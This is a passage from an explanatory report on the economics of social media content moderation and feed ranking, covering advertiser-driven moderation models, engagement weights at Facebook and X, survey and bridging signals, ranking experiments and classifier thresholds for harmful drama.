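(L − r × f) × (r × (u + f) − L) / (2 × c × (1 + r × g) − (L − r × f)²)

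With the same numbers as before, the platform would remove the following shares of the risky content:

| Moderation cost (c) | L = 0.3 | L = 0.4 | L = 0.5 | L = 0.6 | L = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 31% | 43% | 57% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 5.5% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

If moderation costs less than 0.12 in this example, the platform always removes more content as advertisers become more sensitive. Above that cost, the share removed peaks at a loss a little above 0.5 and then falls. At a loss of 0.7, only about 3% of potential advertisers would buy on an unmoderated platform, and modest moderation would win back too few to cover its cost. Madio and Quinn suggest that this could help explain why advertisers are often dissatisfied with platforms' moderation and have turned to boycotts. It also means that moderation may be weakest in languages where it costs most, since software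 works poorly on some languages and regional dialects.

### How large the effects are

No study has measured f, L and g together on one platform, but there is some evidence on each. The taste for risky content, f, depends on whether people join and stay, so it can be positive for content they say they dislike. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts in an experiment and concluded that platforms face a trade-off between curbing toxicity and raising engagement. Tumblr, a blogging platform, banned pornography in late 2018, partly to reassure advertisers, and lost nearly 30% of its traffic.

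Advertisers do react to some harmful drama. In 2018, Nintendo and other sponsors left the Italian edition of *Big Brother* after it broadcast bullying among the housemates. Ordinary losses are harder to measure. Park and De Freitas (2026), in *Automated Comment Moderation Enhances Social Media Advertising Performance*, studied the comments under a brand's own ads. A money-transfer company ran an ad on the review site Trustpilot for five months, then paid a vendor to hide harmful comments and answer others for the next five. The share of clicks that led to a completed registration rose from 1.67% to 1.94%, a gain of about 16%, but anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed.

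A second test, on Facebook and Instagram, ran managed and unmanaged campaigns side by side, which removes that problem. But it produced only 22 purchases against 15, a gap that chance could easily explain. Park and De Freitas ran both field tests with the vendor that sells the service. In an online experiment with 398 participants, hiding two abusive comments raised the stated likelihood of clicking "Shop now" from 36.9 to 47.2 on a 100-point scale. The tests make it plausible that hostile surroundings reduce advertisers' sales. They are weaker evidence about L, which Madio and Quinn define as a loss from being on the platform at all. An advertiser that can hide the comments itself also has less need to press the platform to do it.

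The best evidence concerns g, the nuisance of ads. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. For some of them, the extension hid most ads after Facebook had delivered them. This cut ads as a share of the content they saw by 82%, but their time on Facebook rose by only about 6% over six weeks. That rise was not statistically significant in the main analysis, though it was in versions that gave less weight to extreme users. The extension worked only on desktop computers, but a nine-year experiment inside Facebook that removed ads for a random 0.5% of all users found a similarly weak response.

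A small nuisance cost makes moderation more attractive, because the platform can take on the advertisers it gains without losing many users. In the example above, removing every ad from the fully moderated platform would enlarge the audience by 20%, from 0.50 to 0.60. The Facebook result suggests an increase closer to 7%, which corresponds to a g of about 0.16 instead of 0.5. With a reputational loss of 0.4 and a moderation cost of 0.1, the platform would then remove 42% of the risky content, up from 31%. This estimate is rough because the experiment measured how long existing users stayed, while the model concerns whether people join.

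### Moderating to keep users

A platform may also moderate when its advertisers don't care about content. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) models a platform whose advertiser pays the same amount for every user. People differ in how extreme their posts are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone enjoys posting, and people with more extreme posts enjoy it more. Everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. The platform can remove all posts above some level, and the people who would have written them leave.

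A platform funded by ads wants as many users as possible. It moderates if the mild users it gains outnumber the extreme users it loses, which happens when people care more about reading than about posting. A subscription platform also has to consider what each user will pay. In the table, reading has a maximum value of 0.18. The results follow from the formulas that Liu and his co-authors derive.

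| Enjoyment of posting | Ad-funded platform | Subscription platform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Removes the most extreme 40%; the mildest 60% join | Removes the most extreme 65%; the mildest 35% join |
| 0.4 | Removes the most extreme 40%; the mildest 60% join | Removes nothing; the most extreme 24% join |
| 0.8 | Removes nothing; the most extreme 67% join | Removes nothing; the most extreme 31% join |

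Liu and his co-authors predict that an ad-funded platform is more likely to moderate than a subscription platform, but that when both moderate, the subscription platform is stricter. A fee deters mild users first, because they get the least from posting. The subscription platform must therefore either accept an audience that favors extreme content or moderate strictly and charge mild users a low fee. As a result, they expect subscription platforms to have either the most extreme content or the least extreme.

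They tested this by hiring people to grade the written rules of 103 social media platforms. Only two platforms did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Ad-funded platforms tended to have less restrictive rules than subscription ones. Both patterns fit the theory, but the first rests on two platforms, and written rules can differ a good deal from what a company enforces.

Their model also gives reason to doubt the common promise that better moderation software will solve the problem. A subscription platform always gains from more accurate moderation because it can adjust its fee. An ad-funded platform may lose users when its software improves, so it has less reason to pay for the improvement.

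An experiment on Twitter supports the idea that moderation can keep users. For *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) collected 6,000 tweets, nearly all containing slurs about disability, and reported a random half of them to Twitter as hateful. Reported tweets were 1.4 percentage points more likely to disappear within three weeks. The people who posted them tweeted and liked about as much as before and were no less hateful. But the people they had been replying to became about 10% more active, or 13.4% where human readers had judged the tweet to be an attack. If targets of abuse see more ads once Twitter acts, the added revenue covers part of the cost of moderation.

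But the size of that effect is hard to believe. Twitter told Jiménez-Durán that, apart from the removals, it had found violations by 6.6% of the reported accounts. If those cases and the extra removals produced the whole effect, the targets involved would have had to more than double their activity. Twitter did not disclose every penalty, so the true share of penalized accounts may be higher, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

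Jiménez-Durán also tested whether users value moderation. In a survey of 3,000 American Twitter users, some learned that Twitter acted on 3.6% of hateful tweets and others that it acted on 9.1%. The figures differ because one uses a stricter definition of "hateful". Both groups wanted almost the same payment to give up social media for a week, $33.70 and $33.60. Either users care little about a change of that size, or they don't connect it with what they see in their own feeds.

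### Would subscriptions produce better content?

Critics of ad-funded feeds often propose subscriptions as the remedy, but the models only partly support them. Liu and his co-authors find that a subscription platform may be stricter, or may specialise in the worst content. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and his co-authors used the results of their Facebook experiment to simulate a switch from ads to a subscription. Profits stayed about the same, but people used the platform less and benefited less from it, because a fee deters them far more than ads do. When users could choose between ads and a paid version, about 17% paid and the totals hardly changed. These simulations hold the quality of content constant, so they don't test the main argument for subscriptions, which is that they would improve it.

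In *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*, Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim (2026) let the platform choose how much to invest in content quality. Their platform sells access as well as showing ads, as many news sites and streaming services do. It must keep its cheap version unattractive enough that keen users will still pay for the better one. When ads become more profitable, the platform wants to show more content to people on the cheap version. High-quality content would then give paying users a reason to switch to that version, so the platform invests less in quality. A platform that earns money only from ads also invests less in quality when ads become more profitable.

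When users enjoy risky content, Madio and Quinn's condition also implies that moderation becomes less likely as r, the value of each user to advertisers, rises. Moderation is profitable only if the loss L exceeds r × f. In the example with a loss of 0.1 and f of 0.2, moderation would become profitable only if r fell below 0.5.

### Too much moderation, too little, and what a government could change

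Madio and Quinn compare a platform's level of moderation with the level that would maximise total welfare, defined as the platform's profit plus the gains of advertisers and users. Their main measure counts users' dislike of risky content but not their enjoyment of it. On this measure, the platform removes too much when users are nearly indifferent to the content and advertisers would lose a lot from it, because it serves the advertisers and users hardly react. It tends to remove too little when users strongly dislike the content, because further moderation would bring in more advertisers, and the additional ads would drive away some of the users whom moderation had pleased. It also removes too little when users enjoy the content and advertisers' losses are moderate, because leniency attracts users.

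If welfare includes users' enjoyment, the platform's choice stays the same but the ideal amount of moderation falls, so over-moderation becomes more common. For harmful drama, this means counting the audience's enjoyment of a humiliation stream as a benefit. With or without users' enjoyment, the welfare measure leaves out the harm to the person being humiliated. Similarly, Jiménez-Durán concludes that Twitter's moderation could be consistent with users' interests, but acknowledges that this holds only if the harm done outside the platform is small.

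A government could require more moderation than the platform would choose, as Germany did for illegal content in 2017. In Madio and Quinn's model, the platform responds by raising its ad price, but by less than advertisers gain from appearing beside safer content, so more of them buy. Users see less of the risky content and more ads. The audience grows only if users' dislike of the content is greater than L × g / (2 + r × g), which is 0.08 in the example with a loss of 0.4. With the lower nuisance cost suggested by the Facebook experiment, the threshold drops to 0.03. If ads bother users that little, whether the audience grows depends almost entirely on whether they like the content the rule removes.

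A tax on each ad sold makes attracting advertisers less worthwhile, so the platform moderates less. In the example with a loss of 0.4 and a moderation cost of 0.1, a tax of 0.1 per ad, a little under half the price, reduces the share of risky content removed from 31% to 23%. A tax on each user increases moderation when users enjoy the risky content, because a large audience becomes costly and the platform gives more weight to its advertisers.

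Ichihashi and his co-authors reach the opposite result on ads. In their model, anything that makes ads less profitable raises investment in quality. The results differ because the investment serves different groups. Madio and Quinn's platform moderates largely to win advertisers, so it stops moderating when advertisers are worth less. In the other model, advertisers are indifferent to content, and better quality helps the platform charge its users. An ad tax would therefore tend to weaken moderation done for brand safety, but might improve content on a platform that earns part of its revenue from subscriptions.

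Competition also has mixed effects. Madio and Quinn model two platforms that compete for the same users, with advertisers able to buy space on both. They find that fiercer competition reduces moderation unless users dislike the risky content by more than L × g / 2. This threshold is 0.10 in the example, or about 0.03 with the lower nuisance cost. Where users enjoy the content, a stricter platform risks losing them to its rival.

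### What the models leave out

Madio and Quinn treat the supply of content as fixed, so removing videos of feuds doesn't affect how many more of them creators film. Chen, Li and Preuss let creators respond to exposure, but their advertisers don't mind what appears beside an ad. None of these models includes both creators who respond and advertisers who care. If creators make less of whatever a platform removes, moderation costs less over time and the platform should do more of it, but if they learn to stay just inside the rules, moderation costs more.

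Madio and Quinn's model also assumes that all advertisers have the same reputational loss. In reality, some advertisers will buy space that others refuse, which limits the fall in price and weakens the pressure on the platform. Madio and Quinn consider this case only briefly and expect it to complicate their results without overturning them. They also assume that the loss doesn't depend on how many people see the ad, as in a public scandal. When they make it proportional to the audience, the main results still hold in a weaker or stronger form.

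The model's most important omission is personalised placement. Everyone in the model sees the same content and ads, and risky content harms an advertiser wherever on the platform it appears. Real platforms choose ads and posts for each user and can keep a given ad away from a given post. If such controls reduced the reputational loss in the example from 0.4 to 0.1, the platform's revenue with all the risky content left up would rise from 0.027 to 0.082. That is more than the 0.060 it would earn by removing the content. Tools that protect advertisers could therefore remove the platform's financial reason to moderate, even though users would still see the same feuds.

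## Changing what the ranking rewards

To change the feed itself, and not only where its ads appear, a platform has to change the score that orders the posts. It can reweight the actions it already predicts, or add predictions of things other than engagement, such as users' survey answers, "not interested" reports, raters' quality judgements, or approval from people who usually disagree. It can take years to learn how such a change affected users and creators.

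### Facebook's points for comments and anger

Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" update of January 2018 worked largely by giving different weights to different types of interaction. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal described in 2021, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30.

Facebook introduced the emoji weight in 2017, a year before the others. In ranking a post, an angry reaction counted as much as a heart and five times as much as a like. The Washington Post, also working from leaked documents, reported that Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to four likes in 2018 and to zero in September 2020. By then its own researchers had found that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation, toxic language or low-quality news. After the cut to zero,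 people saw less misinformation and less violent content, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

Publishers noticed the 2018 change quickly. According to an internal report on Poland, one political party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. That is one team's estimate of its own behavior, and the larger data set that Zaman and colleagues studied points instead to non-political pages posting less.

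The gains for users were small. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collected the evidence, much of it from leaked Facebook documents, after a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Facebook had kept a "holdout" group of users on the old ranking. Compared with that group, 0.5% more people on the new ranking reported the highest level of satisfaction, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Facebook partly reversed the change in 2021, when it stopped counting predicted comments and shares in ranking political posts.

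### The weights that platforms use now

X publishes the most detail. On 13 August 2026 it added its working weights to its public code. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that copying a post's link then counted 40 times as much as a like. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* lists the weights as of early December: 0.708 for a like, 20 for copying the link or sending the post privately, 20 for a reply between two people who follow each other, and −55.72 for a tap on "not interested". Mick is an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, so the list is an outsider's interpretation.

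At these weights, a rise of one percentage point in the predicted chance of "not interested" cancels a rise of 79 points in the chance of a like. But people rarely give negative feedback. On Facebook in 2022, they used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If X's users behave similarly, "not interested" affects scores less than half as much as likes do, averaged over all posts, because its weight is 79 times as large but people use it about 200 times less often.

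Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so a single weight can be misleading. The penalty for "not interested" rose from 43.2 in August to 55.72 in December. But the value of copying a link fell from 40 likes to 28 over the same months, which suggests that X also raised the weight on likes. If the link weight was 20 all along, a like had a weight of 0.5 in August, and the "not interested" penalty equaled about 86 likes. By December, the penalty would have been smaller when measured in likes.

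X has also changed how it treats replies. When Twitter first released ranking code in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, and a reply that the post's author responded to counted as much as 75 retweets or 150 likes, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. X now labels posts that fish for replies, and by its own description the ranking ignores predicted replies to those posts. Mick could not confirm that this last step is live, because one switch is missing from the public code. Outsiders also cannot yet be sure that the published weights match the running system. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in July 2026 to let third parties check, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

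X says that a model based on Grok, the language model from its sister company xAI, now does the ranking. Social Media Today reports that Musk said the feed has been "purely AI" since November 2025. According to the code that X released in May 2026, the ranking model uses Grok-1's architecture and replaced almost all of the features that engineers used to design by hand, but it still predicts engagement from a user's past likes, replies and shares. Separate classifiers examine what posts contain to detect spam, sort posts by category and enforce rules.

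Meta describes its ranking only in words. On Reels, Facebook's short videos, the system scores the final 10 to 100 or so candidates by how relevant and valuable it expects the viewer to find them, according to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*. Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) reported that in October 2025 Meta added a "Not Interested" button to Reels, which feeds into the ranking. Outsiders know less about the other two large video feeds, YouTube and TikTok. YouTube has said that it trains a model on viewers' survey answers and that it uses labels for sensational tabloid videos and for authoritative ones. Press reports in December 2021 indicated that TikTok predicted watch time, likes and comments.

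### Surveys, "not interested" and bridging

Surveys are the most direct way to add stated preference to a score, but a platform can question only a tiny share of viewers about a tiny share of posts. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how engineers predict the missing answers. Every day, Facebook asks viewers in a random sample of sessions one question: how well does this video match your interests, from 1 to 5? Engineers convert the answers to yes or no and train a small model to predict them for everyone else. The model's inputs include the main ranking model's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like. The predicted probability of a yes becomes one more term in the final score.

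In the survey, when Meta's older rules marked a video as matching a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised that to 63.2%, so more than a third of its matches are still wrong.

The effect of a survey term depends on how well the model predicts viewers' answers. The invented tutorial and feud clip scored 0.51 and 0.94 under comment-heavy weights. Suppose 70% of viewers would say yes to the tutorial and 30% to the feud. If the model predicts this perfectly, a survey weight above about 1.1 puts the tutorial first. A weak model might predict 54% and 46%, and the weight would then need to exceed 5.4. Weak models are normal, and one platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. With a weight as large as 5.4, the model's mistakes also move many posts up or down.

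Meta has tried a more cautious rule, which acts only when the model is fairly confident. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, asked viewers how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. With p as the predicted chance of a positive answer, the ranking changes as follows:

- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus to the score
- if p is below 0.38, subtract a constant × (0.38 − p)
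- otherwise, leave the score alone

They set the upper threshold so that 80% of the boosted predictions would be right, and the lower one so that 60% of the demoted predictions would be. About two in five demoted posts may therefore be ones the viewer would have welcomed, and their creators lose that audience.

Negative feedback is rare but informative. When Facebook began using predicted negative feedback in its ranking in 2022, more people said that posts were worth their time (up 3.3%) and led to useful political discussion (up 4.3%), and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%. But groups can misuse reports to bury posts. Some platforms cap the effect of reports, or give less weight to users with a record of misusing them.

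Bridging rewards posts that win approval from groups that usually disagree. Suppose 12% of Democrats and 2% of Republicans like one post, while 6% and 5% like another. If the two audiences are the same size, the first post has the higher average, 7% against 5.5%. A rule that counts only the group with the lower rate ranks the second higher, 5% against 2%. Twitter built this idea into its crowd-written fact-checks, now called Community Notes. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with politically mixed engagement were of much higher quality than comments that appealed to one side.

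Software can also look for a bridging tone without waiting for readers to show approval. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) reordered comments using classifiers for those two qualities, and readers found the discussion more respectful, trustworthy and interesting. Both methods were designed for political division, though, and fit creator drama poorly. A clip that humiliates someone may amuse Democrats and Republicans equally, and a rule based on cross-party approval would then promote it.

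### What people say about the posts that engagement picks

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues compare what people click on with what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, through their browsers, the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed. They also gathered the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in a mixed order, without knowing which feed each came from. The time-ordered feed shows what people would have seen based only on whom they chose to follow.

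The table gives the difference between the engagement feed and the time-ordered feed in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with time order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
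| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| "I want to see tweets like this", all tweets | +0.06 |
| "I want to see tweets like this", political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking was slightly better than chronological order at showing people what they said they wanted, except for political tweets, where it was worse. The simplest explanation is that anger attracts replies and attention from people who would rather not have seen the tweet. The audit covered one point in time, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

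Milli and her co-authors built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ten that each person rated highest. This feed was less partisan and hostile, mostly because it left out tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, hostility fell a great deal and the feed did not become more one-sided. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected by engagement ranking, so a platform with hundreds of candidates might do better. Nobody used the third feed, so the audit could not measure whether people would have spent less time on it.

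*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) looked for the same gap among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants scrolled through eight posts for a minute and interacted as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but engaged with them no more than with unreliable ones.

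This evidence is weaker than it looks. The analysis covers only 20 people, all selected because they had engaged with low-quality news after giving that type of post one coin or none. Participants had ten coins for eight posts, an average of 1.25 each, so one coin is only slightly below average. The study is more useful for showing how people explain the gap. One participant liked a single conspiracy post and was then shown many more. Participants also designed feeds for an imaginary user, and these had about as much political variety as an engagement-ranked feed. That differs from the Twitter result, perhaps because people are more open-minded when choosing for somebody else.

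### A six-month test on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on real feeds. The team invited researchers to submit algorithms, chose three with the help of a panel of judges and added two of its own. It then randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five or to an unchanged feed. A browser extension intercepted the top 30–50 items from Facebook, Reddit and X, sent them to the team's server and displayed the altered list. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through a US presidential election.

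The main outcome was affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and about the other one.

| Ranker | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation | Direction of change in time on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts with compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No clear effect | Up |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowers insults, moral outrage and attacks on identity | −0.042 SD | Up |
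| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | No clear effect | Up |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties to value | No clear effect | Down |
| Add News | Inserts news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 SD | Up |

Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, equal to about two and a half years of its long-run increase in the United States. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for opponents and support for partisan violence did not change measurably.

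The commercial effects were small. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that one cannot assume every platform has already found the best trade-off between business and social benefit. The rise on X fits that view, since outsiders' changes should not have increased time spent on a feed that already maximised it. But X may have been optimising for something else, such as return visits or ad revenue.

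The new feeds worsened an index of people's experiences on the platforms by 0.038 SD, mostly because of Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Both rankers added posts from unfamiliar accounts to people's feeds, in some cases replacing posts they might have valued. The ranker that combined bridging with less toxicity reduced polarisation without measurably worsening people's experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five.

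The polarisation result needs some caution. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes. If nothing had changed and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% significance test by luck. Polarisation passed at that level, while the worse user experience and the extra time on X passed a stricter 1% test. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although those who dropped out did not differ measurably from those who stayed. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones, which probably made the measured effects smaller.

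In a ten-day experiment on X, cited by Stray and colleagues, Piccardi and others (2025) ranked hostile partisan posts lower, which narrowed the warmth gap by 2.1 points. In another test on X, by Gauthier and others (2026), people switched between the algorithmic and time-ordered feeds. This had mixed effects on engagement and political opinions and no effect on polarisation. Changing what the algorithm promotes appears to reduce polarisation more than removing the algorithm does.

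### Whether users come back

Engagement is only a proxy, so the test of a new signal is long-run retention, or whether people keep returning. According to *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), executives would give up a lot of engagement for more retention. Engagement is still a useful proxy. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly time-ordered feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a time-ordered feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

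But the engagement that keeps people coming back is not always the kind that is easiest to get. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and added watch time. Clicks fell at first, and retention later rose. Three tests with quality signals show how much the length of a test can matter:

| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube lowers the rank of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
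| Facebook removes some quality signals for a random group | Views up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |
| Meta adds its return-visit survey to video ranking | Sessions per user up 0.03% after 14 days | No long-run result published |

A company that judges a change after two weeks, as is common, would have rejected YouTube's improvement and kept Facebook's mistake. The first two results are public because a YouTube executive described one and somebody disclosed Facebook's internal records of the other. Platforms may well have run other quality experiments that failed and were never made public.

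The newer tests are larger but shorter. Meta's interest survey raised the share of high ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2% in a test on more than 10 million people, and Meta says retention also rose. The return-visit survey that Bakhshi and colleagues tested produced only 3 extra sessions per 10,000, with an error margin almost as large as the gain. Its effect on quality was clearer, with reported content down 1.36% and "not interested" taps down 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that a two-week test cannot establish long-run value.

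The two Meta results also conflict. Bakhshi and colleagues collected between 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each of three survey questions in 18 countries. Answers to the return-visit question raised the accuracy of a model predicting who would come back the next day from 78% to 83%. Answers about interest, or about whether the video was worth the user's time, did not improve the model. Yet Meta says that adding the same interest question to the Reels ranking improved retention. A question can fail to predict one person's next visit and still improve a whole feed, because the feed applies the predicted answer to every video. Even so, the answer to one question guarantees little about another outcome.

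In all of these cases, the companies kept engagement in the ranking and added quality signals to it. The right additions can probably pay for themselves within months. No one has tested whether a feed ranked mainly by users' stated preferences could support the same business.

### What the new signals cost

The first drawback companies notice is a drop in use in the first weeks, which often counts against a team whose targets cover too short a period to capture the benefit. Measurement problems last longer than this drop. Survey answers come from the minority who respond, so Meta reweights them to resemble the whole user base. Answers also depend heavily on wording. For example, people respond quite differently to "Does this post make you angry?" and "Would this post make people angry?" On five-point scales, people give mostly fours and fives, so YouTube once offered a scale that ran from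 "not good" through "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Whoever chooses the survey question has power over the ranking. Participants in a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues noted that a company can try different wordings until a harmless-sounding question justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Using outside experts' ratings only shifts this power. A platform that adds news from approved outlets has to decide who approves them, and a language model's judgement of what Republicans and Democrats would value is a guess about millions of people. Engagement weights contain value judgements too, as the angry face reaction showed, but users can at least see that nobody is grading the posts.

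Ranking by stated preference can also narrow what people see, as it did in the Twitter audit. Bridging counteracts this on politics but disadvantages posts that matter a great deal to one group and little to everyone else. For example, a strict bridging rule would bury a minority's complaint about its treatment if it drew no approval from the majority.

Defenders of engagement ranking also argue that clicks show what people prefer, arguably more reliably than surveys do. Watching a video takes time, while answering a survey takes little effort and lets people claim better taste than they have. Some of the evidence supports this argument. Twitter users slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, only between 1% and 10% of them opted out of it, and people who received more credible news reported a worse experience.

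Clicks, however, partly reflect where the platform put the post. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular page with the same ten posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that people would choose it by about 40%, but did not change how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought it was. Few participants named position as a reason for their choices. Unless engineers correct for position, a ranking system trained on clicks is partly trained on the effects of its own earlier rankings.

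The YouTube and Facebook experiments raise a deeper problem for the argument that platforms should give people what they choose. Clicking on a post today and returning to the platform next year are both choices, and they sometimes favour different posts. Even someone who trusts only behaviour must decide which behaviour should count.

Clicks and most surveys also measure only the viewer's response, so neither score includes the views of the person a clip humiliates. A question such as Facebook's "good for the world" comes closer to accounting for that person, since it asks viewers to think about people other than themselves.

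## Showing harmful drama less, or removing it

A platform can also act on a whole category of content, whatever score its ranking formula gives the posts. Staff define the category, and engineers train a classifier to estimate whether each post belongs to it. The company then chooses a threshold, the classifier score above which it acts. It can remove the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or leave it up with a warning label. It can also cut the creator's pay as a separate penalty.

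### From a definition to a threshold

A toxicity classifier learns the definition its human raters were given. In their experiment with toxic posts, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues relied mainly on Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. Raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to make someone leave the discussion. Detoxify predicts the share of raters who would call a text toxic, so a score of 0.3 means about three in ten.

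That definition concerns how a text reads, but harmful drama also depends on who gets hurt. Raters would need to watch the video, know something about the participants and judge whether it humiliates one of them. They would work more slowly and probably disagree more often, so the classifier would learn from less consistent labels.

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that acting on an innocent post is C times as bad as leaving a harmful one alone, and that p is the probability that a post is harmful. Acting is worthwhile when p is greater than C × (1 − p), so:

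threshold = C / (C + 1)

If wrongly removing a post is nine times as bad as missing a harmful one, the platform should remove a post only when the estimated probability that it is harmful is above 0.9. Wrongly demoting a post does less damage, and if it is only as bad as missing a harmful one, the threshold for demotion falls to 0.5. The makers of toxicity classifiers also vary the threshold with the purpose, treating text as "suspect" from about 0.3 but recommending 0.7 for research on harassment.

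A platform can also vary demotion with the score p, for example by multiplying each post's ranking score by 1 − p. The invented feud clip, which scored 0.94 under comment-heavy weights and has a p of 0.6, would then drop to 0.38. The tutorial, which scored 0.51 and has a p of 0.05, would drop only to 0.48 and rank first.

### Why so many flagged posts are innocent

When a category is rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can wrongly flag many posts. Suppose that 5% of 1,000,000 posts are harmful drama, and that the classifier catches 80% of these 50,000 posts and wrongly flags 3% of the other 950,000. It flags 40,000 harmful posts and 28,500 innocent ones, so 42% of the flagged posts are innocent. The table shows what might happen if the platform moved the classifier's threshold for flagging posts.

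| Threshold | Harmful posts caught | Innocent posts flagged | Innocent share of flagged posts | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 46,000 (92%) | 95,000 (10%) | 67% | 4,000 |
| Middle | 40,000 (80%) | 28,500 (3%) | 42% | 10,000 |
| High | 27,500 (55%) | 4,750 (0.5%) | 15% | 22,500 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the high one avoids flagging 23,750 harmless posts but misses another 12,500 harmful ones. Rarer categories are harder to filter accurately. If only 1% of posts were harmful, the same classifier at the middle threshold would flag 37,700 posts, 79% of them harmless.

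A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake. One that caught 90% of harmful drama and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest would be wrong about 9.5% of the posts it flagged. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a similar error rate for content removed for breaking its rules. About one in ten removals was a mistake, and mistaken removals made up less than one in every thousand pieces of content posted. The second figure is lower because it also counts the posts Meta never removed, which are the vast majority.

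Large language models may improve these rates. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits them with cutting nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, though nudity is much easier to define than humiliation.

Classifiers are especially likely to wrongly flag posts that repeat an abuser's words, such as a reporter quoting a streamer's insults, a comedian imitating a bully or a victim describing the abuse. Detoxify's developers acknowledge that harmless profanity can push scores too high, and that the software has trouble with text unlike its training data. It can recognise some hostility without swearing, and gave "Women are not as smart as men" a score of 0.63. But the text alone is often not enough to tell a victim's account from an attack, because the difference depends on who wrote it and about whom.

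These mistakes can make the policy work against its purpose. A text classifier may hide a victim's angry description of a humiliation stream but allow the stream itself if its caption is polite. Giving the classifier the video, the thread and the author's role should help, as should human review of doubtful cases, but both cost more.

### Early demotions at YouTube and Facebook

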